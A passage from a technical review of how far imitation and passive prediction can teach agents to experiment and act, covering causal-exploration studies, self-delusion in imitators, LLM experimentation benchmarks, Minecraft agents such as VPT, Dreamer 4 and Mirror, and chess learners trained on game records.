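2. Exploit. The results of those interventions are now part of what the model has observed, and they contain everything it needs to work out the structure. Choosing the best action is then a matter of mapping inputs to an output, which passive training can teach in principle.

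To test this in practice, they trained a model to imitate a demonstrator program in a world of five variables, A to E. Each episode had a new causal graph, with new effect strengths and noise levels. The program first set each variable once, choosing 4 or −4 at random. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and took the best action. Because the exploratory values were random, this was often an action it had not yet tried in that episode.

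Training covered 1,277 possible graph structures, and D did not influence E in any of them, even indirectly. At test, D was either the best variable to set or a link in the chain between that variable and E. This was difficult because the network had separate inputs and outputs for each variable, and nothing in its design ensured that what it learned about A and B would also apply to D and E.

The clone still earned close to the maximum reward. Since cruder strategies can also earn some reward, Lampinen and colleagues compared its choices with four of them:

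- repeat the action that had given the goal variable its highest value;
- repeat the action that had changed the goal variable most, reversing it if the change was downwards;
- set the variable with the strongest statistical relationship to the goal;
- do the same after controlling for the other variables.

The clone's actions matched the optimal program significantly more often than they matched any of these. But the clone did need to act, because its performance fell sharply, even on the kinds of graph it had trained on, when the researchers removed the exploration phase or only let it watch the system run undisturbed. It also needed variety in its training, since it generalised less well with 428 training structures than with 1,277, and did poorly with 195.

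A second test had ten variables, with a cue marking the five that mattered in each episode. The clone learned to test each marked variable once and leave the rest alone, even for combinations it had never seen. The cue removed much of the difficulty, since deciding which variables might matter is a large part of real science.

Lampinen and colleagues then moved to a world that the agent saw as pixels. Objects differ in colour, shape and texture, and the agent earns a reward for picking up the object that is unique in whichever one of those features is relevant. In the first three trials, it can use a magic wand to change an object, for example to make it unique in colour, and find out whether picking it up earns a reward. In the final trial there is no wand, and each object is unique in a different feature. Clones learned this task and handled new combinations of features, but they learned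 much better when training also made them predict short explanations, such as that the relevant feature is shape.

Explanations could even supply information missing from the behaviour. In one dataset, every rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the behaviour alone could not show which feature mattered. Clones trained to predict explanations about shape later chose objects by shape, and the same was true for colour and texture.

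Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond next-word prediction, managed a text version of the game. Its prompt held four example episodes, in which the relevant feature was always one of the same two. The model could then handle an episode where the third feature was relevant, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. Results got worse if the demonstrator stopped experimenting once it had the answer. The drop was drastic when texture was the feature that was never relevant in the examples, because texture came last in the testing order and so the demonstrator never tested it.

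These results came from favourable conditions. The demonstrators were optimal or close to it, the cloned agents never had to see the same episode twice, and the worlds were small. Unlike most human experts, the demonstrators also began each episode knowing no more than the learner did, and found the answer where the learner could see how. Lampinen and colleagues expect interactive training to produce more robust strategies in general.

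### When the demonstrator already knows

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses an example with two boxes to show how a demonstrator's private knowledge affects an imitator. One box contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. Someone tells the demonstrator where the prize is, so the demonstrator always opens the right box. The recordings include which box was opened and what was in it, but leave out the tip.

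A model trained on these recordings predicts them as well as possible, giving each box a 50% chance of being opened. Once the demonstrator opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty, because the choice reveals the tip.

When the model chooses a box itself, it has no tip, so it picks at random. If it picks box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, as before, although the real chance is one half. It would have been just as certain about box 2. The model is treating its own action as evidence about the world, which Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

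If θ is the box with the prize and a is the box opened, the mistaken calculation is

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the chances that an informed demonstrator would open box 1 in each case. But no informed demonstrator opened it. The repair is to treat the action as an intervention, which removes those two factors and leaves the original odds:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = ½

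The predicted chance of a prize is then also one half. The model can still learn from what it finds in the box, but not from having opened it.

Over a longer task, this error can stop a model from exploring. Ortega and colleagues modelled a row of five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, playing each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. Its belief that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. If it also counts its own choice as evidence, the belief rises to 33%, because the choice favours machine 3 by six to one and the loss counts against it by only three to one. In one of their simulated runs, an imitator that made this error played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and never tried the best machine. In all three runs where the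 imitator treated its actions as interventions, it settled on the best machine.

A language model has no built-in distinction between words it read and words it wrote. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose a training procedure that teaches one:

1. The model predicts what the expert would do, then draws its own action from that prediction.
2. The environment responds to the model's action, and both go into the history.
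3. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what they would have done, and training makes that answer more likely.

The model's past actions now carry no information about the hidden fact, so the model learns not to treat them as evidence. The procedure resembles DAgger, which asks an expert about situations the learner's own actions led to, but the reason for it is different. A model that copied the expert perfectly would have little need for DAgger, but self-delusion persists no matter how good the model is or how much data it has.

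Recordings alone can't replace the expert here. If the model opens box 2 where the recording shows box 1 being opened, the recording doesn't show what would happen next. Taking the rest from a recording that starts with box 2 doesn't help, because in all of those recordings the prize was in box 2. Ortega and colleagues said that learning from demonstrations in this situation is an open problem and in general requires assumptions about what the demonstrators knew.

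This is compatible with the success of Lampinen and colleagues. Their demonstrator's experiments did not depend on any hidden fact, so the factors that caused the trouble were equal and cancelled out. The problem is also small if the observations soon reveal what the expert knew. The result depends on whether the records show people finding things out or acting on what they had already found out, and human text contains many examples of both. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that guesses at random that a paper's author is Maxwell. The people who wrote its training text generally knew such things before they wrote them down, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author.

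Douglas and colleagues showed that practice can reduce the delusion without an expert. They trained a small model on recordings of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting every time, while the correct settings of the other five changed and were known only to the experts. The model learned to predict that the lock would open once it had flipped the last switches. They then retrained it on its own attempts, marking those that left the lock shut as failures. The gap between its predicted and actual chances of success shrank about eightfold. Its rate of finding the right code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, while a model trained only on random play reached 0.05%. So nearly all the skill came from the demonstrations, and practice mainly corrected the model's predictions about whether it had succeeded.

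They also identified a related problem in models asked to act like a successful player. Suppose a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and starting with a diamond but picking any heart later loses. Among people who play at random, those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, so two-thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model that copies the winners will usually start with a heart too, even though it would follow a diamond with two more and win. Each time it retrains on its own winning games, its chance of starting with a diamond rises, from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Experiments seem especially prone to this problem, because a test is only worthwhile if later moves use the result.

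### How well language models experiment

The commercial language models in recent tests were generally trained with reinforcement learning as well as prediction, so their scores can't show what prediction alone would have achieved, though they do indicate which parts of experimenting are still difficult.

Designing the experiment seems to be harder than interpreting it. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models over 6,727 episodes in which an agent pays for observations and experiments, then has to name the direct causes of an outcome. The variables had random names, so a model could not rely on facts it had read. In the simpler, linear version, 94.4% of the errors that could be traced to a stage came from the design of the experiments. One model found the right structure in 14 of 15 cases when it was given data from properly controlled experiments, but in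 only 9 when it was given the same amount of data from poorly controlled ones.

A controlled experiment in this setting holds the other variables fixed. If a drug lowers stress and lower stress improves sleep, giving people the drug will improve their sleep, but only an experiment that holds stress constant can show whether the drug also affects sleep directly. Raising the budget 125-fold lifted success from 17% to 78%, but only 15% of linear episodes at the larger budget included a controlled experiment. The models mostly used the larger budget to test more candidates. Three models that never ran controlled experiments unprompted did run them when given a five-step written procedure, but they still did not match stronger models.

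An agent can predict well without identifying the causes correctly. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents had to predict a property of an imaginary crystal and state the causal graph behind it. With six variables and only observations, GPT-5.2 predicted correctly 92% of the time but scored 0.47 out of 1 for the graph. When it could also intervene, its prediction accuracy fell to 80% and its graph score rose to 0.80. Giving the smaller GPT-5-mini ready-made records of interventions on a four-variable problem raised its prediction accuracy to 90% but made its graphs worse. Agents tended to stop early, with about half of their interventions unused and, in failed runs, with a hypothesis that contradicted their own data. Having them check the hypothesis against the data raised accuracy on four-variable problems from 48% to 60%.

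Simple programs have beaten language models at this kind of work. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) hid rewards in a tree where some branches look promising at first but lead to poor rewards. With 36 queries, GPT-5 (without its extended reasoning mode) found 58% of the best possible reward, while a program of a few lines found 94%. Splitting the 36 queries among several independent attempts helped the models, although the researchers proved that it could not help an ideal searcher. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) report that a classical algorithm recovered causal graphs better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But random guessing slightly outscored GPT-5.4, and the researchers present the results mainly as a check on the benchmark.

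People benefit from running their own experiments too. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave adults four objects and a machine that some of the objects could switch on. When the machine needed two objects together, 69% of the people who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests. GPT-5 did well on this simple task. It found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 harder trials, compared with 34 of 51 people, and when it succeeded it used slightly fewer tests than people did. The weakest of the six models succeeded in one of 24 trials.

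Newer models have improved quickly at exploring unfamiliar environments. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test in which the player has to work out how an environment behaves and what the goal is. In March, humans could solve all of its environments, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. We can't tell from the score which part of the model's training caused the improvement.

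### What interactive training changes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, compared imitation with reinforcement learning directly, using slot machines again. Their demonstrator was a standard program called UCB, which has to discover the best machine. It adds a bonus to each machine's average payout, and the bonus grows while a machine goes unplayed, so UCB never gives up on one for good. They trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model either on 32,000 of UCB's decisions, with the arithmetic written out, or by reinforcement learning. Each version then played 64 games of 300 rounds:

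| Player | Rounds on the best machine | Games in which it abandoned the best machine by round 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.1% | 0% |
| UCB itself | 80.6% | 3.1% |
| Model imitating UCB's records | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on payouts | 79.8% | 1.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarded for matching UCB | 85.7% | 7.8% |

Imitation did about as well as reinforcement learning on payouts. This is the same kind of game that produced self-delusion in Ortega's imitator, but here the recorded player was finding out which machine was best. A 3-billion-parameter model failed to improve from payouts alone and learned only by imitating UCB. But imitation was more brittle. A model trained on machines paying 0 or 1 made arithmetic errors when payouts could be negative, and then didn't follow its own calculations.

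Neither kind of training made the models explore for longer. Most of the gain came from settling on a good machine sooner, and the last column suggests that they sometimes settled too soon, although 6.2% is only four games. The model rewarded for matching UCB learned a version of the formula in which the bonus for a neglected machine no longer grows. Late in a game, UCB nearly always plays the machine with the best average, so the model could earn most of its reward by doing the same.

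Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each attempt separately, so a failed attempt gets no reward for the information it revealed. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead gave a 4-billion-parameter model three attempts at the same task and credited earlier attempts with part of the reward from later ones. Between attempts the model wrote a note on what had gone wrong, and training rewarded notes that led to success. The researchers report gains over ordinary reinforcement learning of 11 percentage points on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. With one of the ordinary methods, the model solved 48.8% of Minesweeper boards at the first attempt and only 51.6% within three, so the extra attempts added little. The new method requires restarting a task from the same position, which is easy in Minesweeper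 but often impossible in a laboratory.

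## Minecraft: from recorded play to a diamond

The slot-machine games in the last section ended after 300 decisions. Finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions at 20 a second, according to Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Players dig up the blocks that make up the game's world and turn them into tools. Someone who starts with nothing has to work up to a diamond in stages:

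1. Hit a tree until it yields logs, then turn the logs into planks, sticks and a crafting table.
2. Make a wooden pickaxe at the table, and use it to mine stone.
3. Make a stone pickaxe, and use it to mine iron ore.
4. Build a furnace, smelt the ore into ingots, and make an iron pickaxe.
5. Dig deep underground, past monsters and lava, and mine a diamond.

Each game generates a new world, so memorising a route doesn't help. Random trial and error would almost never collect even one log, because breaking it off a tree takes 60 attack actions in a row. A policy that tossed a coin at every step to decide whether to attack would manage that about once in a billion billion attempts. But people have uploaded hundreds of thousands of hours of their own play, so getting a diamond is a good test of whether recordings can teach a long chain of steps.

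### Learning from web video

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, tried to turn those uploads into a policy at OpenAI. The obstacle was that a video shows the player's screen but not the player's hands. They got around it in four steps:

1. They paid contractors $20 an hour to play while a program recorded the screen, the keys and the mouse.
2. They trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of these recordings. It sees the frames after an action as well as those before it, so its job is much easier than a policy's. (It is easier to see that a player has jumped than to predict that they are about to.) It got 90.6% of keypresses right on recordings it had not trained on.
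3. They searched the web for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. A classifier then removed other game modes and clips with logos or faces on top, which left about 70,000 hours.
4. The inverse dynamics model labelled those 70,000 hours, and a network with half a billion parameters learned to predict the labels from the frames up to that point.

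Up to this point, the training was entirely passive. The policy learned from recordings of people playing, with the actions labelled by a model trained on contractors' keypresses. It received no rewards and played the game only in tests.

The cloned policy could chop down trees, make planks, swim, hunt animals and climb by jumping and placing blocks under itself. But it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors, and got no further in the sequence of items leading to a diamond.

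Baker and colleagues then trained the policy a little more on narrower recordings. After training on about 3,000 hours of web video from the first minutes of new games, it made 2.5 times as many crafting tables but showed no new behaviours. Training on about 420 hours of contractors building a simple house worked much better, and the policy began to make wooden and stone tools. Those contractors often spent their first two minutes making these tools, and their recordings included real keypresses instead of inferred ones.

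The web video still mattered, because the model learned to make stone tools from the same house recordings only if it had first trained on all 70,000 hours. Before the extra training on houses, the policy's play stopped improving a third of the way through pretraining, yet later snapshots kept giving better results after that extra training. Prediction was apparently building up skills that the policy didn't show without it.

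### What online practice added

The next stage was online reinforcement learning in the real game. The policy played about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, or roughly 22 years of play, and earned a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. It also paid a penalty for drifting away from the cloned policy, much like the anchor in the driving experiments. The starting point made an enormous difference:

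| Starting point | How far it got |
|---|---|
| Random weights | A few sticks; never learned to collect logs reliably |
| Clone of web video | Iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| Clone of web video, then of early-game video | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamond in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
| As above, but without the penalty for drifting | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

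Human players trying to make a diamond pickaxe got an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, a diamond in 15% and the diamond pickaxe in 12%. So with practice, a policy that could barely make a crafting table reached human level at getting diamonds.

The early-game video taught the clone no visible new behaviours, but after practice the clone trained on it got diamonds, while the plain clone got no iron. Baker and colleagues think the plain clone failed at smelting because it was too unlikely to try it, even with the right materials. The extra prediction seems to have produced the occasional successes that reinforcement learning needs. The penalty also helped, probably by keeping the clone from forgetting later skills while it practised early ones. For example, the clone had watched people smelt iron, but it couldn't use this until it could collect the ore.

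VPT's failure when trained from random weights depends partly on its controls. DreamerV3, an agent by Hafner and others, learned to collect diamonds without any human data in about 1,400 hours of play. But it could read its inventory directly and craft an item with a single command, whereas VPT had to drag items around a menu with a mouse. So some of what VPT learned from the recordings was how to use the mouse and keyboard.

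### Dreamer 4: practising inside a prediction

Dreamer 4, which Hafner and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, never played the real game during training. It used 2,541 hours of gameplay recorded by OpenAI's contractors, including the video, the actions and a log of events such as "mined iron ore". Training had three phases.

**World model.** One network compresses each frame into a list of numbers, z. Another learns to predict the next z from the earlier frames and the player's actions. In training, it receives a mixture of the right answer and random noise,

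z̃ = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × z

where τ is somewhere between 0 and 1, and has to recover z. To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in four steps, where similar models often need 64 or more. This makes it fast enough to run at 21 frames a second on one GPU, slightly faster than the game itself.

**Policy and reward.** The researchers then add outputs that predict the recorded player's next actions and whether a reward arrives. Both predictions depend on a label for one of 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore. The part of the network that predicts the next frame has no access to this label. If it did, it might learn that players labelled "mine iron ore" tend to find ore, and predict ore because of the label instead of the digging, which would be the same kind of mistake as the brake-light one in the driving section.

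**Imagined practice.** The policy starts from a recorded moment and chooses an action, the world model predicts the next frame, and so on, while the reward output scores the result. Another output estimates how much reward is still to come. A step counts as good if things went at least as well as that estimate and as bad if they went worse. Training then minimises

½ × average of log π(a) over bad steps − ½ × average of log π(a) over good steps + 0.3 × distance from the cloned policy

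where π(a) is the probability of the action taken, and the distance is the same measure (KL divergence) that VPT used. Good actions become more likely and bad ones less likely. The size of the surprise doesn't matter, only its direction, which stops tasks with large rewards from crowding out the others.

### Separating cloning from practice

Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game. They also tested partial versions, which show what each phase contributed:

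| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, cloned, early-game version | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloning from random weights | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Cloning from Gemma 3 | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Cloning from the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| The same, then imagined practice (Dreamer 4) | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Google's Gemma 3 was pretrained on text and images with far more data and computing power than Dreamer 4, but it was a worse starting point than a model that had learned to predict Minecraft video. Learning to predict the video raised the iron pickaxe rate from 0.6% to 16.9% without any practice (second and fourth rows).

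Imagined practice hardly changed the stone pickaxe rate, but it raised the iron pickaxe rate by about 70% and produced the only diamonds. It also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe in successful runs from 17.0 minutes to 13.3. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in seven of 1,000 episodes (0.7%), while the clone found none. If the two agents were equally likely to find diamonds, the chance of all seven going to Dreamer 4 would be 1 in 128, so the difference is probably real. Still, only about one in 41 of Dreamer 4's runs that made an iron pickaxe went on to find a diamond.

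Practice in the real game worked far better. After online reinforcement learning, VPT found diamonds in almost 20% of episodes that were one-sixth as long as Dreamer 4's, although this took about 194,000 hours of play. InfoQ (2025) quoted Hafner as saying that Dreamer 4 "is still far from human-level play".

The table is also a little unfair to VPT. It shows the version trained further on early-game video and leaves out the one trained on house building, which did make stone tools. The other agents also received instructions during the game, which VPT did not.

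### What people supplied besides the recordings

Hafner and colleagues call Dreamer 4 the first agent to obtain diamonds "purely from offline data". This is accurate in that the agent's actions could not affect the recordings it learned from. But the recordings contained human players' behaviour and their actual keypresses, and the rewards came from the event log. The researchers also wrote 25 instructions for the agent to follow in order, starting with 10 logs, 20 planks and one crafting table.

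Without that list of task instructions, a clone built on the same world model made a stone pickaxe in 38.4% of episodes instead of 89.4%, and an iron pickaxe in 0.1% instead of 16.9%. For the iron pickaxe, the instructions raised the success rate more than imagined practice did.

Dreamer 4 probably needed a human plan because distant rewards were discounted so heavily. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.997, so a reward one minute away keeps about 2.7% of its value and one 20 minutes away keeps almost none. Imagined practice could therefore improve the agent's performance on each subtask, but it gave the agent almost no incentive to collect wood in order to get a diamond much later.

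The agent practiced by trial and error in a neural network instead of the game. More common kinds of offline reinforcement learning, such as those used on game records, learn directly from logged moves. The table's strictest test of passive prediction is the clone built on the world model, which never found a diamond.

The paper also says that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT. That is roughly the ratio between the 270,000 hours of video that VPT's web search returned and Dreamer 4's 2,541 hours. But VPT's policy trained only on the 70,000 hours left after filtering, about 28 times Dreamer 4's total. The hours weren't equivalent either, since Dreamer 4's recordings had true action labels and logged events, while VPT's web video had inferred actions and no rewards.

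### How many actions need labels

A world model needs to know what its own actions do, but it may not need many examples. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of theirs on all 2,541 hours of video while hiding most of the actions. They then gave each one the actions from an unseen recording and compared its predicted frames with the real ones. On the scale below, 0% is a model that never saw any actions and 100% is a model that saw all of them:

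| Actions available | Pixel accuracy (PSNR) | Structural similarity (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |
| All of the ordinary world, none of the Nether or End | 76% | 80% |

The last row tests transfer. The Nether and the End are separate regions of the game. The Nether is full of lava and red blocks, and the End has yellow blocks and black towers. The model was trained on video from both, but the only video labeled with actions came from the ordinary world. It still predicted fairly well what those actions would do in the other two regions. A model trained without footage of the Nether made poor predictions there, so the video was needed.

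These scores measure predictions of 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds, not success at a task. The agent that found diamonds was trained with actions for every hour of its recordings.

VPT's results suggest a similar number, though. Baker and colleagues trained inverse dynamics models on different amounts of contractor play, used each one to label the same web video, and trained a behavioral clone on each set of labels. With less than 10 hours of contractor play, the clones crafted nothing. Performance rose quickly up to 100 hours and very little after that, so about $2,000 of recordings would probably have been enough for most of the project. Standard Intelligence used the same recipe, with a much larger labelled set, for FDM-1, its model for operating a computer.

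### Where the world model goes wrong

To check how faithful the world model was, Hafner and colleagues had a person attempt 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall, riding a boat and using a furnace. The player completed 14, compared with five in Oasis, the best earlier Minecraft model, partly because Oasis would fill in large structures after the player had placed only a few blocks.

But the world model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds. If a player walks away from a crafting table for longer than that, nothing in the model's input records where the table was. Inventory items are also sometimes unclear or change into something else over time, which is a serious handicap for practising a task that consists largely of turning some items into others. The researchers describe the model as far from a full copy of the game.

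Errors like these are dangerous because a policy that practises inside the model can learn to exploit things that would never happen in the game. Dreamer 4 is partly protected because its imagined rollouts start from recorded moments and the penalty keeps the policy close to what human players did. The researchers also trained the frame predictor on a representative sample of play instead of selected successes, to keep its predictions from becoming too optimistic.

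Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied where such errors come from. They trained a smaller model, largely following Dreamer 4's recipe, on 200 simulated control tasks and arcade games. Its hallucinations, meaning predictions that look plausible but depart from how the environment really works, came in three forms:

- It could misread the scene before predicting anything. Shown an unfamiliar maze, it might put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
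- It could ignore the action, so the predicted video looked the same whatever the player did.
- It could drift into impossible events during a long rollout, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

All three were concentrated in situations that the training data rarely covered. The researchers could also detect them from the model's own behaviour. For instance, repeated runs of the same prediction with different random noise differed most where the model was likely to be wrong.

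Hansen and Wang reduced the errors in two ways. They sampled the existing data more evenly across tasks, which requires no interaction. For tasks the data didn't cover, they sent an agent to the places where the model seemed least reliable and trained the model on what happened there. As few as 50 real runs were enough to adapt the model to an environment it had never seen. They didn't test Minecraft, but the same difficulty should apply there, since resampling recordings can't show what happens in a situation nobody recorded.

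### A diamond without practice

A year after Dreamer 4, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, got more diamonds from recordings with no practice at all, real or imagined. Their system, Mirror, divides the problem differently. Any model of how a person plays has to account for both the next action and the next frame, and probability theory allows two ways of splitting that up:

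P(action | history, task) × P(next frame | history, action)

= P(next frame | history, task) × P(action | history, next frame)

Dreamer 4 learns a policy and a world model, while Mirror learns a video model and an inverse dynamics model. Mirror's video model generates the next second or two of what a skilled player's screen would show, and the inverse dynamics model predicts which keys and mouse movements would produce it. The agent carries those out, observes what happened and generates a new plan from there. The video model holds the knowledge of how to do the task, and it can learn from video without action labels.

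With an inverse dynamics model trained on human keypresses, Mirror found a diamond in 7 of 128 hour-long episodes (5.5%), nearly eight times Dreamer 4's rate of 0.7%. With so few successes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, but even the low end is above Dreamer 4's rate. Every learned part of this version of Mirror was trained by passive prediction.

The comparison doesn't show that prediction beats practice on equal terms. Mirror's video model has 14 billion parameters, compared with Dreamer 4's 2 billion in total, and it was trained on web video before it was trained on Minecraft recordings. People also supplied the plan again, through a hand-written program that reads the agent's inventory and health, checks whether a menu is open, and sets the next item for the video model to get. The researchers used the event logs to cut the training recordings into clips for each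 item.

Ryu and colleagues also tried removing the human action labels. The inverse dynamics model then starts out not knowing what any key does, and learns in a loop:

1. The video model generates a plan, such as a tree breaking.
2. The inverse dynamics model guesses the actions, and the agent tries them in the real game, sometimes with random noise added.
3. The inverse dynamics model trains on what happened. Even a failed attempt is a correct example of what those keys do.

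If the agent is standing in front of a tree and doesn't know how to chop it, the video model keeps showing the tree breaking until the noise happens to produce the right action, which then goes into the data. An agent exploring at random would also have to find by chance the whole sequence of actions leading up to the tree.

After about 140 hours of play, this version got as far as a stone pickaxe 72.7% of the time and an iron one 15.6% of the time, but it found no diamonds. Dreamer 3 made iron pickaxes in 1.7% of episodes after the same amount of play, even with rewards, simplified crafting and faster mining. Mirror's training was interactive, since its actions determined its data, but it had no reward. Training episodes did end if the agent missed loose deadlines for obtaining certain items, which the researchers concede could have acted as a mild form of selection. This is close to the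 bicycle example in the introduction, since the agent learned what good play looks like from video and how to carry it out from practice.

The same method can work for tasks that are hard to define a reward for. One such task asks the player to make a beautiful waterfall, then take a picture of it. After five hours of play, Mirror succeeded in 36% of attempts, where success only required placing the water and ending up facing it. A version of VPT cloned from demonstrations of the task never succeeded. Neither agent could build a village house or an animal pen.

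The self-taught version fell short of a diamond because of ordinary distribution shift. Its imperfect control of the keys led it into positions that human players rarely get into, and the video model often couldn't generate a way out. The training clips included only 9.5 hours of people mining diamonds. To see whether a better planner would help, Ryu and colleagues replaced the video model with VPT's reinforcement-learned policy, which played ahead in a copy of the game while Mirror received the frames but not the key presses. Mirror then found diamonds after about 80 hours of play, though it was following a planner that had learned from years of trial and error.

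## Chess, Go and StarCraft: what game records can teach

The Minecraft agents that learned only from recordings played much worse than the people in those recordings. Chess and StarCraft II offer a better test of whether a learner can surpass the players it learned from, because both have millions of recorded games and a rating for every player. StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players build armies and fight over a map. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%.

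### Outvoting individual mistakes

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained networks on games from the chess website Lichess, using only those by players below a certain rating. The networks learned passively, by predicting the next character of each game's written record, without a board or a list of the rules. They received no reward, although the records included who won. Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, set to three different strengths.

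The networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. A third, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, played no better than the best of those players.

The improvement depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a network favours its most likely prediction. At temperature 1, the network plays each move about as often as people did, while near 0 it always plays the most common one. Suppose 40% of players find the right move in some position and the other 60% split evenly among six blunders. The network plays the right move 40% of the time at temperature 1, but always plays it near 0, because only 10% of players choose each blunder.

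The same vote can combine specialists. If one player knows openings, another knows endings and each plays at random elsewhere, the right move still gets the most votes in both openings and endings. None of this works without the lower temperature. Zhang and colleagues proved that if every player contributes equally in every position, a network at temperature 1 can't beat the best of them, since its expected score is the average of theirs.

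Most of the benefit of lowering the temperature came from a small number of positions. By Stockfish's estimate, it raised the weakest network's average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%, but by more than five percentage points in some positions. That makes sense in chess, where one blunder can lose an otherwise decent game.

Voting fails when people make the same mistake. If 60% of players fall for one trap, the network will fall for it every time. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of players rated up to 1500 than in those of weaker players, which may be why the strongest network gained nothing. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated player by more than random errors. They also say their results show that a network can remove human errors, and are no evidence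 that it can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

### Joining the best parts of different games

A vote gives the loser's moves as much weight as the winner's. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the scores, which lets it combine parts of different recordings. Suppose that two people drive from home to the airport, and both cross the same bridge on the way:

| Driver | Home to bridge | Bridge to airport | Total |
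|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ring road, 10 minutes | High street, 50 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Ben | Market square, 40 minutes | Motorway, 15 minutes | 55 minutes |

A clone that copies each driver half the time takes 57.5 minutes on average, and a clone of Ben alone takes 55. Offline reinforcement learning can do better by estimating Q(s, a), the total reward from taking action a in situation s and choosing well afterwards:

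Q(s, a) = r + max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward (the negative of the minutes spent), s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. At the bridge, the motorway is worth −15 and the high street −50, so the best value is −15. The ring road is therefore worth −10 − 15 = −25, and the market square −40 − 15 = −55. The learner takes the ring road and then the motorway, and arrives in 25 minutes by a route that nobody in the log drove.

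Researchers call this stitching. It requires recordings that overlap, because if Ben had used a different bridge, there would be nothing to join. Copying only the winners doesn't achieve it, because Ben won despite a bad first choice, and that choice would be copied too.

### Copying a stronger player's judgement

Voting and stitching can both work without a teacher who is better than the recorded players. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) used a better teacher, the chess engine Stockfish 16, to score every legal move in positions from 10 million Lichess games. At 50 milliseconds a move, the 15.3 billion scores would have taken a single processor about 24 years. A network with 270 million parameters learned to predict these scores. It plays the legal move with the highest predicted score, without looking further ahead.

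The network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level and far above most of the players whose games supplied the positions. Against other programs it was rated 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that supplied the scores. One possible reason for the gap is that people tend to resign lost games, while programs play on, and the network was poor at finishing games. It could identify several winning moves but sometimes switched between plans, so the researchers let Stockfish choose the move in overwhelmingly won positions.

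The network's training was entirely passive, but its skill came from Stockfish's search through possible continuations. Distillation between language models raises the same issue. Ruoss and colleagues think this kind of learner is unlikely to do much better than its teacher, which they note limits how quickly the method could introduce unknown capabilities.

Self-play has no such ceiling. In a tournament, a self-play network from the open-source program Leela Chess Zero reached a rating of 2418 without search, while the Stockfish-trained network reached 2299, although the two differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. With search, Leela reached 2858. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a later Leela network plays at grandmaster level without search.

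### Moves that nobody tried

Because Stockfish scored every legal move, the data from Ruoss and colleagues included good estimates for moves that no human had played. An ordinary log has results only for the moves that people chose, so an offline learner has to guess about the rest.

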